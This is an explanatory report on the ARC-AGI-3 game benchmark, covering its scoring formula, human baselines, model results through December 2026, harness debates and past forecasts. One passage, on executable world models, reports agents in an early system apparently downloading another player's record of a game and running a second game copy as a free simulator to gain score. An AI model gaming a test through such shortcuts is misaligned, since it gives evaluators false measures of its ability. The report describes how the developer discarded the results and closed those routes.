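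Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one, but most ARC-AGI-3 games are hidden. The Foundation says the hidden games are harder for both people and AI, and their rules overlap little with those of the public games. Lukas Donkers, one of the designers, told Push to Talk that training on the public games probably would not help much with the hidden ones.

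This makes it harder to prepare for the test by practising on close copies of the public games, which the Foundation thinks happened with the grid puzzles. A company could still generate practice games in large numbers, because ARC Prize has published the software that runs the games and a guide to writing new ones. The Foundation regards such training as a form of overfitting. Outsiders have to rely on the Foundation's account of how different the hidden games are from the public ones.

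### How the score works

Chollet's 2019 formula divided skill by prior knowledge and experience, but scores on the grid puzzles measured only skill. ARC-AGI-3 also measures part of the experience by counting every action the player takes to explore a game. It does not count thinking, running code, or practice on other games before the test. ARC Prize recalled in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that before the launch it had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games the AI could solve.

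The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE:

```
level score  =  (human baseline / agent's actions)²
                (at most 1.15, and 0 for an unfinished level)

game score   =  weighted average of the level scores
                (level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, ...)

total score  =  average of all the game scores
```

Here is an invented game with five levels. The agent completes the first four and fails the last:

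| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | failed | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15 and the last column to 5.5, so the agent scores 5.5/15, or 36.7%. It completed four of the five levels and never took more than twice as many actions as the baseline.

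Without the squaring, the same agent would score 46.7%. The Foundation squares the ratio because it thinks an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person should get less than half the credit. The weights also lower this agent's score, which would be 50% if they were equal. Later levels count more because the first ones are easy, while the later ones test whether the player has understood the game.

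*momom2's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that the squaring makes the score informative only near human level. The example of two other agents supports this. One finishes all five levels but takes three times as many actions as the baseline, and scores 11%. The other matches the baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck, and scores 20%. Most people would probably say that the first agent understood the game better. The low scores at launch, when no leading model reached 1%, are therefore weak evidence of how many levels a model could finish given plenty of moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also warns against comparing these scores with those on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

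An agent that beats the baseline can score up to 1.15 on a level, which can make up for a weaker score on another. But its score for the whole game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, so an agent that finishes four of five levels can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however quickly it finishes them.

The Foundation's paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. Its formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.15², or about 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's official documentation also sets the maximum at 115%, so the cap must apply after squaring. An agent reaches this maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. Results in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) fit this reading. Its agent matched or beat the baseline on 66% of the levels it completed and earned 115% on 62% of them.

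Finally, the Foundation stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, because a full test of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed at that point would earn only 4%. That is true of the level itself. But an agent that is stopped on level 2 also loses the chance to do well on the later levels, which are worth more. (The cut-off also means that the Foundation's own example, an agent that takes 100 actions against a baseline of 10 and scores 1%, cannot occur in its official tests.)

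### How well people played

The Foundation recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for taking part and $5 for each game they finished. They played each game once, without instructions, and the staff asked them to stop after about 20 minutes on a game. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of people as 458.) A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had finished every level.

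ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." These numbers measure different things. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% follows from the rule for including games. The 0.26% is an RHAE score, which also depends on how many actions the models used.

ARC Prize has published the results of everyone who played the 25 public games. Here are six of them:

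| Game | Players | Finished the game |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| ft09 | 10 | 4 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

Across all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 games, fewer than half the players reached the end. Many players who didn't finish still got far. For example, only two people finished bp35, but another four completed eight of its nine levels.

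These results probably understate what people can do. Half of the unsuccessful attempts in the whole study lasted less than six minutes, which means many people gave up long before the time limit. As in the ARC-AGI-2 study, participants earned a bonus for each success, which gave them a reason to skip hard games, though the Foundation excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort.

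OpenAI used the official records of play to estimate that the average person would score 48% on the public games, on the scale used for AI systems. The company had an interest in a low number, since it was arguing that the benchmark understated its own model's ability. But 48% is plausible even though people finished only 42% of their attempts, because they also got credit for the levels they completed before stopping. The LessWrong critic estimated 40% to 80% from graphs in the Foundation's paper.

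At launch, the human baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among about ten players. Critics complained that this compared AI with an unusually good player. ARC Prize found that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the baseline. It also found that because scores were capped at 100% per level at the time, a player who easily beat the baseline on almost every level still lost points for one weak level.

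ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median player as the baseline and raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates both changes to 14 April. In the invented game, an agent that needs 9, 9, 18, 18 and 35 actions beats the baseline on the first four levels and falls short on the last. It would score 91% under the old cap but scores 100% under the new one. So ARC Prize is not quite right that a score of 100% means matching or beating the median player on every level.

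ARC Prize wrote that the two changes together raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point. An increase that small makes sense for models that completed hardly any levels, but it seems too small for people. If the second-best player took 40 actions on a level and the median player took 50, the score of someone who took 60 would rise from 44% to 69%.

The new baseline for each level is the median among the people who completed it, not among everyone who tried the game. If an even number of people completed the level, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two. When only two or three people completed it, the median player is also the second-best, so the change makes no difference. For example, only two of the 14 players completed the last level of bp35, and the slower of the two sets the baseline. An agent that matches the baseline on every level has done considerably better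 than the average tester, who left some levels unfinished.

ARC Prize has not published the same records for the 110 hidden games used for the official scores. If those games are harder for people too, as the Foundation says, the average person would probably score below 48% on them.

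## March to December 2026: ARC-AGI-3 scores rise from below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games. The same model scored 62.7% with a simpler harness, so much of the argument over these scores is about what software should surround a model while it plays.

The table shows official scores, with the cost of the whole run where ARC Prize published it. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness, which ARC Prize began reporting with GPT-6 Astra, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

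| Date | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models at launch | 0.26% or 0.51% | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% ($26,098) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
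| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize (2026) announced the 0.26% score at the launch. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, gives 0.51% for the best model of that month. The figures probably differ because ARC Prize changed its scoring in April. The Opus 5 score comes from Four Signals' *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and the December scores from Faisal.

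### How the first models failed

In May, ARC Prize studied 160 runs in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 played the public games. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures:

- **Noticing an effect but not what it is for.** In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the top left corner. Within six moves, Opus had found that one control turned the container and another applied paint. It never combined the two, and scored 0% on a game that eight of eleven people had finished.
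- **Mistaking the game for a famous one.** GPT-5.5 treated ls20, in which the player carries a symbol to a matching exit, as a version of Breakout. It also scored 0%. In other games, the models wasted moves on rules from Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban.
- **Winning a level for the wrong reason.** Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleports the active character. The theory was wrong, but the level was forgiving. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered.

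Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 produced more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In a game with mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect but went on to consider Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs in which it asked the model to explain more. That may have changed how the model played. Some of these failures may also have another cause. In July, OpenAI found that its models had been forgetting their reasoning after every move, which would make it hard to combine observations from different turns and easy to drop a correct theory.

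### The harness dispute

The ARC Prize Foundation had decided that official scores must come from a generic harness, without tools or features built for the games, because it worried that developers would put their own understanding of the games into the software. In its 2026 paper, the Foundation gave the example of a model that scored 97.1% on one game but 0% on another with the same special harness. Two games are a small sample, but they show that a high score with a special harness may not carry over to another game.

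In April, the Foundation also added its own entry, the "Human Intelligence Harness", to a public leaderboard. The Foundation described it as "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness", and it scored 95.3% on the public games.

OpenAI had a different complaint. Its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8%. They looked at its attempts and found two problems with the harness:

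1. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.
2. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold only about 43 screens. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) gives human baselines for the 25 public games that add up to 17,135 actions, or nearly 700 a game on average. A model that took as many actions as the human baseline would therefore lose sight of the first level's screens long before it reached the last level.

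OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise a long conversation, which it calls compaction, instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as many tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had completed any level after the first. OpenAI gave no score for either change alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

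OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but its two settings contain no information about the games. It trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The Foundation's example of 97.1% and 0% is an argument against harnesses tailored to particular games, not against a general form of memory.

ARC Prize partly accepted this. It now reports results from both harnesses side by side because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, where each model has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model plays the games using the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

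The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players did not forget their thoughts after every key press. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but its identical conditions can still favor some models, because a model that relies on hidden reasoning loses more than one that happens to write good notes. Gemini 4 Argon scored 48 points lower on the Standard harness than on the Provider Adapter, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points lower. Some of the gap between those two drops may come from how much each model relies on hidden reasoning and how well it writes notes.

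The adapter also makes the models harder to study. ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves for Astra, so it has less to examine than in its May analysis.

### Writing a game down as a program

While ARC Prize and OpenAI were arguing over memory, outside developers were building much more elaborate harnesses for the public games. Many of them had a model write down the rules of a game as a program, called an executable world model. Sergey Rodionov's first agent, which *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* describes, works like this:

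1. The agent makes some moves and records every screen.
2. It writes a program that works out the starting state, predicts how each action changes it, and draws the resulting screen.
3. A checking program replays the recorded actions in this model. If a single cell differs from the real screen, the agent has to revise the rules.
4. The controlling software regularly tells the agent to simplify its program by replacing special cases with general rules.
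5. The agent searches inside the program for a series of actions that completes the level. These imagined moves are free, because only real actions count towards the score.
6. It plays the plan in the real game, one action at a time, and stops as soon as a screen differs from the prediction.

Here is an invented game with a single row, in which the agent controls A:

```
                  real screen     program predicts

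start               A . # G          A . # G
press "right"       . A # G          . A # G
press "right"       . A # G          . . A G
```

The agent's first program moves A one cell to the right with every press. The third line contradicts this, so the agent adds the rule that # blocks A. The new program matches all three screens, but so would one in which A can move right only once per level. Replaying the record can disprove a program but can't prove it correct. It also can't show whether reaching G wins the level, so the agent still has to guess.

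Rodionov's first agent, using GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting, finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games with the official harness. The public games are easier, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The failures ARC Prize found in May were evidently not fixed limits of the model.

An agent that can run code can also look for shortcuts. In an early version of Rodionov's system, one agent seems to have found the real name of the game dc22 and downloaded a record of someone else's play. Another seems to have started a second copy of a game and used it as a free simulator. Rodionov discarded those results, hid the game names, cut off general internet access and stopped agents from starting second copies.

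By the end of July, agents of this kind had completed the public games. These are some of the entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores and ARC Prize does not normally verify them:

| Date | System | Score on public games | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2026 | Read-Grep-Bash Agent | 50.2% | – |
| 4 May 2026 | DreamTeam | 38.1% | $18,000 |
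| 15 May 2026 | OpenClaw | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| 1 July 2026 | OPINE-World | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| 9 July 2026 | NOOA | 85.1% | $332 |
| 15 July 2026 | Rodionov's agent | 99.0% | $400 |
| 29 July 2026 | Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 |

The costs are not comparable. Rodionov ran the agent on flat-rate ChatGPT subscriptions and warned that paying by the token would cost far more. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) estimated that the listed run would have cost $13,600 to $15,500 at per-token prices, over 30 times the stated figure.

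Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which also tests a program against the full record and uses that program to plan. It scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. But if Opus scored below 80 on a game, Schema played the game again with Fable and kept the better result. Lehmann and colleagues point out that taking the better of two attempts can raise a score but cannot lower it.

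PRO-LONG, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, is simpler than Schema. It writes every observation, action and outcome into one long log, and the model searches the log with ordinary programming tools. It doesn't require the model to write the game's rules as a program, though models sometimes do. PRO-LONG scored 94.6% in a single pass with Fable 5, and 97.4% after its developers reran some games. It won first place in the 2026 paper contest, according to Faisal.

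Tycho lets the model choose whether to use a program that encodes the game's rules. One agent plays the game and can ask a second agent to build or repair the program. Tycho scored 100% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, using one attempt per game. Opus 5 finished all 183 levels in 6,641 actions, 61% fewer than the human baselines.

### Memory, programs or better models?

So many things differ between these systems that their scores alone don't show what made them work. In June and July, Rodionov compared four versions of the same coding agent. The first only had to describe the game's rules in text. The second also had to keep a program of them. The third received regular prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth also had to check it against every recorded screen. All four could run Python for quick calculations. These are their scores on the public games, in percent:

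| Model and reasoning setting | Text | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with checks scored highest every time, sometimes by less than a point, but it used about two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. Requiring a program but no checks lowered GPT-5.5's scores. Rodionov suggests that the agent spent effort on its simulator that it could have spent on the game.

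The model and its reasoning setting affected the score more than any of these parts. The average score across the four versions rose from 34% with GPT-5.4 at its high setting to 73% with GPT-5.5 at extra high. When Rodionov later used GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, with a slightly improved system, even the text version finished every level. It scored 96.0% and used less than a third as many tokens as the checked version, which scored 98.8%.

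Each version played each game only once, so small differences in score mean little. For example, the checked version scored 85.9% on r11l with GPT-5.5 at the lower setting, but 4.8% at extra high. All ten human players had finished that game.

Lehmann and colleagues found more evidence that accurate programs are not enough. They tried four policies with Claude Opus 4.8. The agent scored 88.5% when the playing agent decided when to ask for a program, and 83.1% when the system automatically repaired the program after every failed check, even though automatic repair made the program match the game much better. An agent can have a program that predicts every screen correctly and still be wrong about the goal, and some of what the program predicts may not matter for the next move.

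Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, did without such programs altogether. Their harness shows the model pictures of the game and stores every past screen, and the model can call up any of them and zoom in. With this harness, Opus 5 scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% on the public games. The researchers also started from the official harness and added the parts of VISTA one by one, using Sol:

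| Change | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with screens as text | 13.33% |
| Screens as images | 47.32% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66% |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82% |
| Two files for notes, and advice on using them | 70.05% |
| Access to every past screen | 94.10% |
| Exact colour values on request | 99.00% |

The biggest gain came from replacing text with images. But the score hardly changed when Han and colleagues put text back into the finished system, which seems to weaken the old complaint that language models can't read grids of digits. Images may have helped because they take up less room. A screen takes about 4,000 tokens as text and about 308 as an image, so a model can keep about 13 times as many screens in context as images. That would have helped most before the researchers gave the model other ways to look back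 at earlier screens.

Access to past screens brought the next biggest gain, 24 points. PRO-LONG's log serves the same purpose, as do the checks in Rodionov's agent, which compare the program with the full record. An accurate memory of the game appears to matter more than writing its rules as a program, but it is not enough by itself. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that the Foundation adapted for the games, scored 5.2% in May even though it had memory and could run code.

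In August, Nvidia reported a score of 100% for Claude Opus 5 using its own harness, AVO, compared with 30% without it. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch headline that called the harness "the real hero". The two scores probably come from different sets of games. The 30% must come from the hidden games, because Opus 5's official score on the public ones was 40.68%, but outside developers normally test their harnesses on the public games.

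The headline also understates the model's contribution. Rodionov's checked version rose from 39% to 99% in successive tests, and the main change between them was the model. Better models also let developers simplify the software around them. DreamTeam divided the work among six specialised agents. Some of its developers then helped build NOOA, a programming framework described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026). They replaced a multi-agent system with one agent and a page of instructions, and NOOA's leaderboard score was more than twice DreamTeam's.

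All these developers worked with public games. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 came out after those games did, so they could have encountered them in training, and Rodionov concluded only that the agents had saturated the public set. The strongest evidence that the ability carries over to unseen games came from GPT-6 Astra in September.

### GPT-6 Astra's scores, moves and notes

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six reasoning settings:

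| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference. Even with reasoning set to "none", where there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping a usable record of the game, as in VISTA and PRO-LONG, rather than from preserving hidden reasoning.

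The runs with the most thorough reasoning also cost the least in both columns, probably because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves, and each move requires another request. In games solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

Astra's best run cost about $342 per game across the 55 games, roughly 27 times the $12.78 or so that ARC Prize paid people per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity to run a brain for one attempt would cost 0.067 cents. Comparing that figure with Astra's cost overstates people's cost advantage, because the price of a model's tokens has to cover far more than electricity.

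With the adapter at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected the opposite before the launch. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, or better.

However, Astra had unlimited time to think between moves, while people had limited time and no bonus for using fewer actions. The result therefore shows that Astra needed less experience of a game than people did, but it doesn't show that Astra needed less computation or time.

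Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes. In the game s5i5, which has mechanisms that the player can lengthen and shorten, it recorded a plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are the mechanisms' colours. Another note, `rotate=(49,18)`, gives the position of the rotation button. In wa30, it wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` to record the player's position, what it was carrying, and which way it faced.

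ARC Prize had seen other models write such notes, but found Astra's more precise and compact. It calls them an improvised algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language. A compact notation is especially useful with the Standard harness, where a model has to record in its notes anything it will need later. GPT-5.5 lacked something like this in May, when it noticed effects without building them into a stable account of the game.

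ARC Prize also gave Astra the PRO-LONG harness, which let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, another for moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with the screen. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The 99.9% score did not depend on such tools, because it was obtained with the Provider Adapter, which adds only memory.

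ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but did not call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. ARC Prize has begun work on ARC-AGI-4.

### The offline contest

Tufa Labs won the offline ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen, the winner of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, came second. Nobody claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3.

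Tufa Labs had also won the 2025 preview contest, but with a very different approach. By 30 June, when ARC Prize awarded a prize for the best entries so far, the team was leading with The Duck, an agent built on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open language model. The Duck treats each game as a programming exercise:

1. The harness turns the state of the game into Python variables.
2. The model looks at the screen as an image, as text, or through a tool that picks out regions, whichever suits the moment.
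3. It reasons, writes and runs some code, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats.
4. When the conversation gets too long, the harness drops the oldest messages and keeps the instructions and the recent history.

Tufa Labs deliberately kept the harness simple. It found that hand-made tools made the model play worse, and attributed its progress to better base models and the use of images. Similarly, the developer of the entry that was third in June had built software to generate several possible actions and choose between them, but the highest-scoring run used none of it.

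The contest continued for months after June, so the final version of Tufa Labs' system may have worked differently. Its 72.56% is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the Standard harness, but the contest let teams design their own harnesses and used a different set of hidden games. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, about 27 points more than Tufa Labs' system. On ARC-AGI-2, the best offline entry had come within five points of the best commercial model.

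The developer of the third-placed June entry also reported that scores on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the contest leaderboard. For that reason, Astra's 99.9% on hidden games deserves more weight than the perfect scores that developers reported on the public games in July.

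## What the designers forecast, and when each version was solved

ARC-AGI-1 lasted just over five years before any system passed 85% on its hidden tasks. ARC-AGI-2 lasted 13 months and ARC-AGI-3 about six. The people who run the benchmark rarely put dates on their forecasts. Several came true, and every one that clearly failed was an underestimate of how fast machines would improve.

### How long each version lasted

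One measure of how long a version took to solve is the time from its release until an AI company's model first reaches 85% on the semi-private tasks. The other is the time until an entry in the offline contest first reaches 85% on the private tasks. Both count calendar months from the month of release, so each figure could be off by up to a month.

| Version | Release | AI company's model | Offline contest entry |
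|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024 (o3-preview): 5 × 12 + 1 = 61 months | Never (best 55.5%, after 60 months) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | April 2026 (GPT-5.5): 12 + 1 = 13 months | December 2026 (four teams): 12 + 9 = 21 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra): 9 − 3 = 6 months | Not yet (best 72.56%, after 9 months) |

"Never" means the offline contest moved on to ARC-AGI-2 before any entrant reached 85%. The 21 months end when the results were announced, slightly after the winning entries were submitted.

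How long ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved depends heavily on which results we count. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, and at ARC Prize's latest price estimate, its 87.5% run cost $456,000 for 100 tasks, against a limit of $10,000. By December 2025, customers could buy GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% for about $1,200 per 100 tasks. If we count only products within the limit, ARC-AGI-1 may have gone unsolved for as long as 73 months, and it was solved only a few months before ARC-AGI-2.

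The date ARC-AGI-2 counts as solved depends on the exact threshold. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% after 11 months, less than one task short of 85%. GPT-5.5 scored exactly 85.0%, so a rule that required more than 85% would move that date to Claude Fable 5's result, after 15 months. Cost doesn't affect the date, since GPT-5.5's run cost only about $224 for all 120 tasks.

Whether ARC-AGI-3 has been solved depends on the harness. Astra passed 85% with the Provider Adapter, but no model has passed 85% with the Standard harness in nine months, and the best score there is 81.2%. Developers using their own harnesses reported scores above 85% after four months, but those scores were on the public games. Astra's best run also cost $18,817, which would exceed the $10,000 limit if we applied it to the games.

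### Knoop's rule of thumb

Mike Knoop gave the clearest dated forecast in Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, an interview recorded about two weeks after the prize launched in June 2024. At the start of that year, he had expected "at least three or four years" to pass before anyone won the Grand Prize. He based this on a rule he had learned from a data scientist at Zapier, "the longer it goes, the longer it goes," which means that a problem that has been open for five years will probably stay open for several more.

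That rule is sensible when the effort going into a problem stays constant, but Knoop was about to offer a million dollars to increase it. A few weeks into the contest, Knoop thought someone would quite likely reach 50% by mid-November and said 85% would be a surprise. Both judgements were right, as the best offline score rose to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024).

On 5 December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop et al., 2024) still called ARC-AGI "the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world". OpenAI announced o3-preview fifteen days later. Knoop's forecast of three or four years referred to the offline contest, where nobody ever reached 85% on ARC-AGI-1. But four offline teams had passed 85% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 by early December 2026, just under three years after the start of 2024, so the forecast was slightly too slow even for that contest.

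Knoop also expected the breakthrough to come from an outsider to the field, but OpenAI, an established AI lab, achieved it first. His doubt that language models "in their exact form" would be part of it is harder to judge. o3 was a language model, but OpenAI had trained it to reason at length, so Knoop could argue that its form had changed.

In his best-known remark of that month, François Chollet said that nobody yet knew how to make models adapt during a test. He was describing the situation at the time and did not say when it would change.

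Few forecasts from outsiders include both a number and a date. One question on the forecasting site Mantic was whether ARC Prize would award any of the Grand Prize before 1 January 2027. EconoTimes reported a win by Yi-Chia Chen in December 2026, which suggests the answer is yes. But the question has no probability attached, so we can't score it as a forecast.

### What o3 would do on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet made the most precise forecast of the series on the day of the o3 announcement. He wrote for ARC Prize that early tests suggested ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score "to under 30% even at high compute", while a smart person with no training could still score over 95%.

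The first half of the forecast was right as far as anyone tested it. The released o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 (Bouchard, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). ARC Prize guessed that o3-preview might reach 15–20% if it spent thousands of dollars on each task, but nobody published a run of that size.

The second half is much harder to check. The San Diego study gives averages for ordinary people, but Chollet was talking about a smart person, and ARC Prize did not have each participant attempt the whole test.

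In the same post, Chollet, one of the best-known sceptics of scaling, expected o3-like abilities to become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline". He was right. A year later, Gemini 3 Flash cost far less per ARC-AGI-1 task than the $5 or so that ARC Prize had paid people.

At the launch of ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, the Foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said that the benchmark exposed gaps in ability that "do not spontaneously emerge" from scaling up. He gave no time frame in the statement that Willison (2025) quoted. Models closed the gap 13 months later, but that doesn't settle whether he was right about scaling. A believer in scaling would credit more reinforcement learning and computing power, while Kamradt could answer that reasoning models were a new idea and did not emerge spontaneously.

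### Predictions that ARC-AGI-3 would need new ideas

In ARC Prize's review of the year in December 2025, Knoop wrote that accuracy on the grid puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, but that efficiency still needed new science. The first judgement held up well, since GPT-5.5 reached 85% four months later. The second remains open until researchers work out why Chen's offline system succeeded.

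Knoop also wrote of ARC-AGI-3, "we think it will require new ideas!" Like Kamradt's statement about scaling, this prediction is hard to test. Any success can be credited to a new idea unless someone says in advance what would count as one.

The game designer Lukas Donkers was more specific. Shortly after ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Push to Talk asked him when an AI system would saturate it. Speaking for himself, not the Foundation, Donkers gave no date but said that only a system built from "a completely new paradigm" would do it. He said that its success probably wouldn't be due to the transformer architecture, and that it might not even use backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. He also said that no big laboratory would solve the games "by throwing money and compute at the problem".

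Six months later, a commercial OpenAI model scored 99.9%. Donkers was wrong, unless OpenAI has stopped using the standard training method without announcing it. The prediction is still useful as a clear, testable version of what many people who doubted scaling believed at the time.

In September 2026, ARC Prize admitted that before the launch it had expected action efficiency to remain "a dividing line between humans and AI". Astra's results contradicted this expectation, though ARC Prize still thinks it holds for brute-force search.

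That expectation had shaped the scoring, which applies a squared penalty for extra actions. If leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people, the squaring does little to separate them, and their scores depend mostly on which levels they finish.

The Foundation did better with a forecast about software. The Decoder reported at the launch that the Foundation expected the best ideas from harnesses to move into the models, as step-by-step reasoning prompts had become a built-in feature of o1. Within months, OpenAI's built-in memory features were enough for a nearly perfect score. These general features do part of the same job as the elaborate game-playing harnesses, but they aren't copies of them.

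This table sets the main forecasts beside their outcomes. "Too slow" means that progress came sooner than the forecast implied.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Organisers of the first contest: nobody will solve 20 of the 100 hidden tasks | Winner scored 20.6% | Too slow, barely |
| Early 2024 | Knoop: at least three or four years to the Grand Prize | Offline teams passed 85% on a harder version in just under three | Too slow |
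| June 2024 | Knoop: 50% quite likely by mid-November | 55.5% | Right |
| December 2024 | Chollet: o3 perhaps under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | About 3% for the released model | Right, as far as tested |
| December 2024 | Chollet: a smart person over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 | Only group averages to compare | Untestable so far |
| December 2024 | Chollet: costs soon competitive with people | $0.17 a task on ARC-AGI-1 within a year | Right |
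| March 2025 | Kamradt: scaling alone will not close the gap | 85.0% after 13 months, by disputed means | Untestable |
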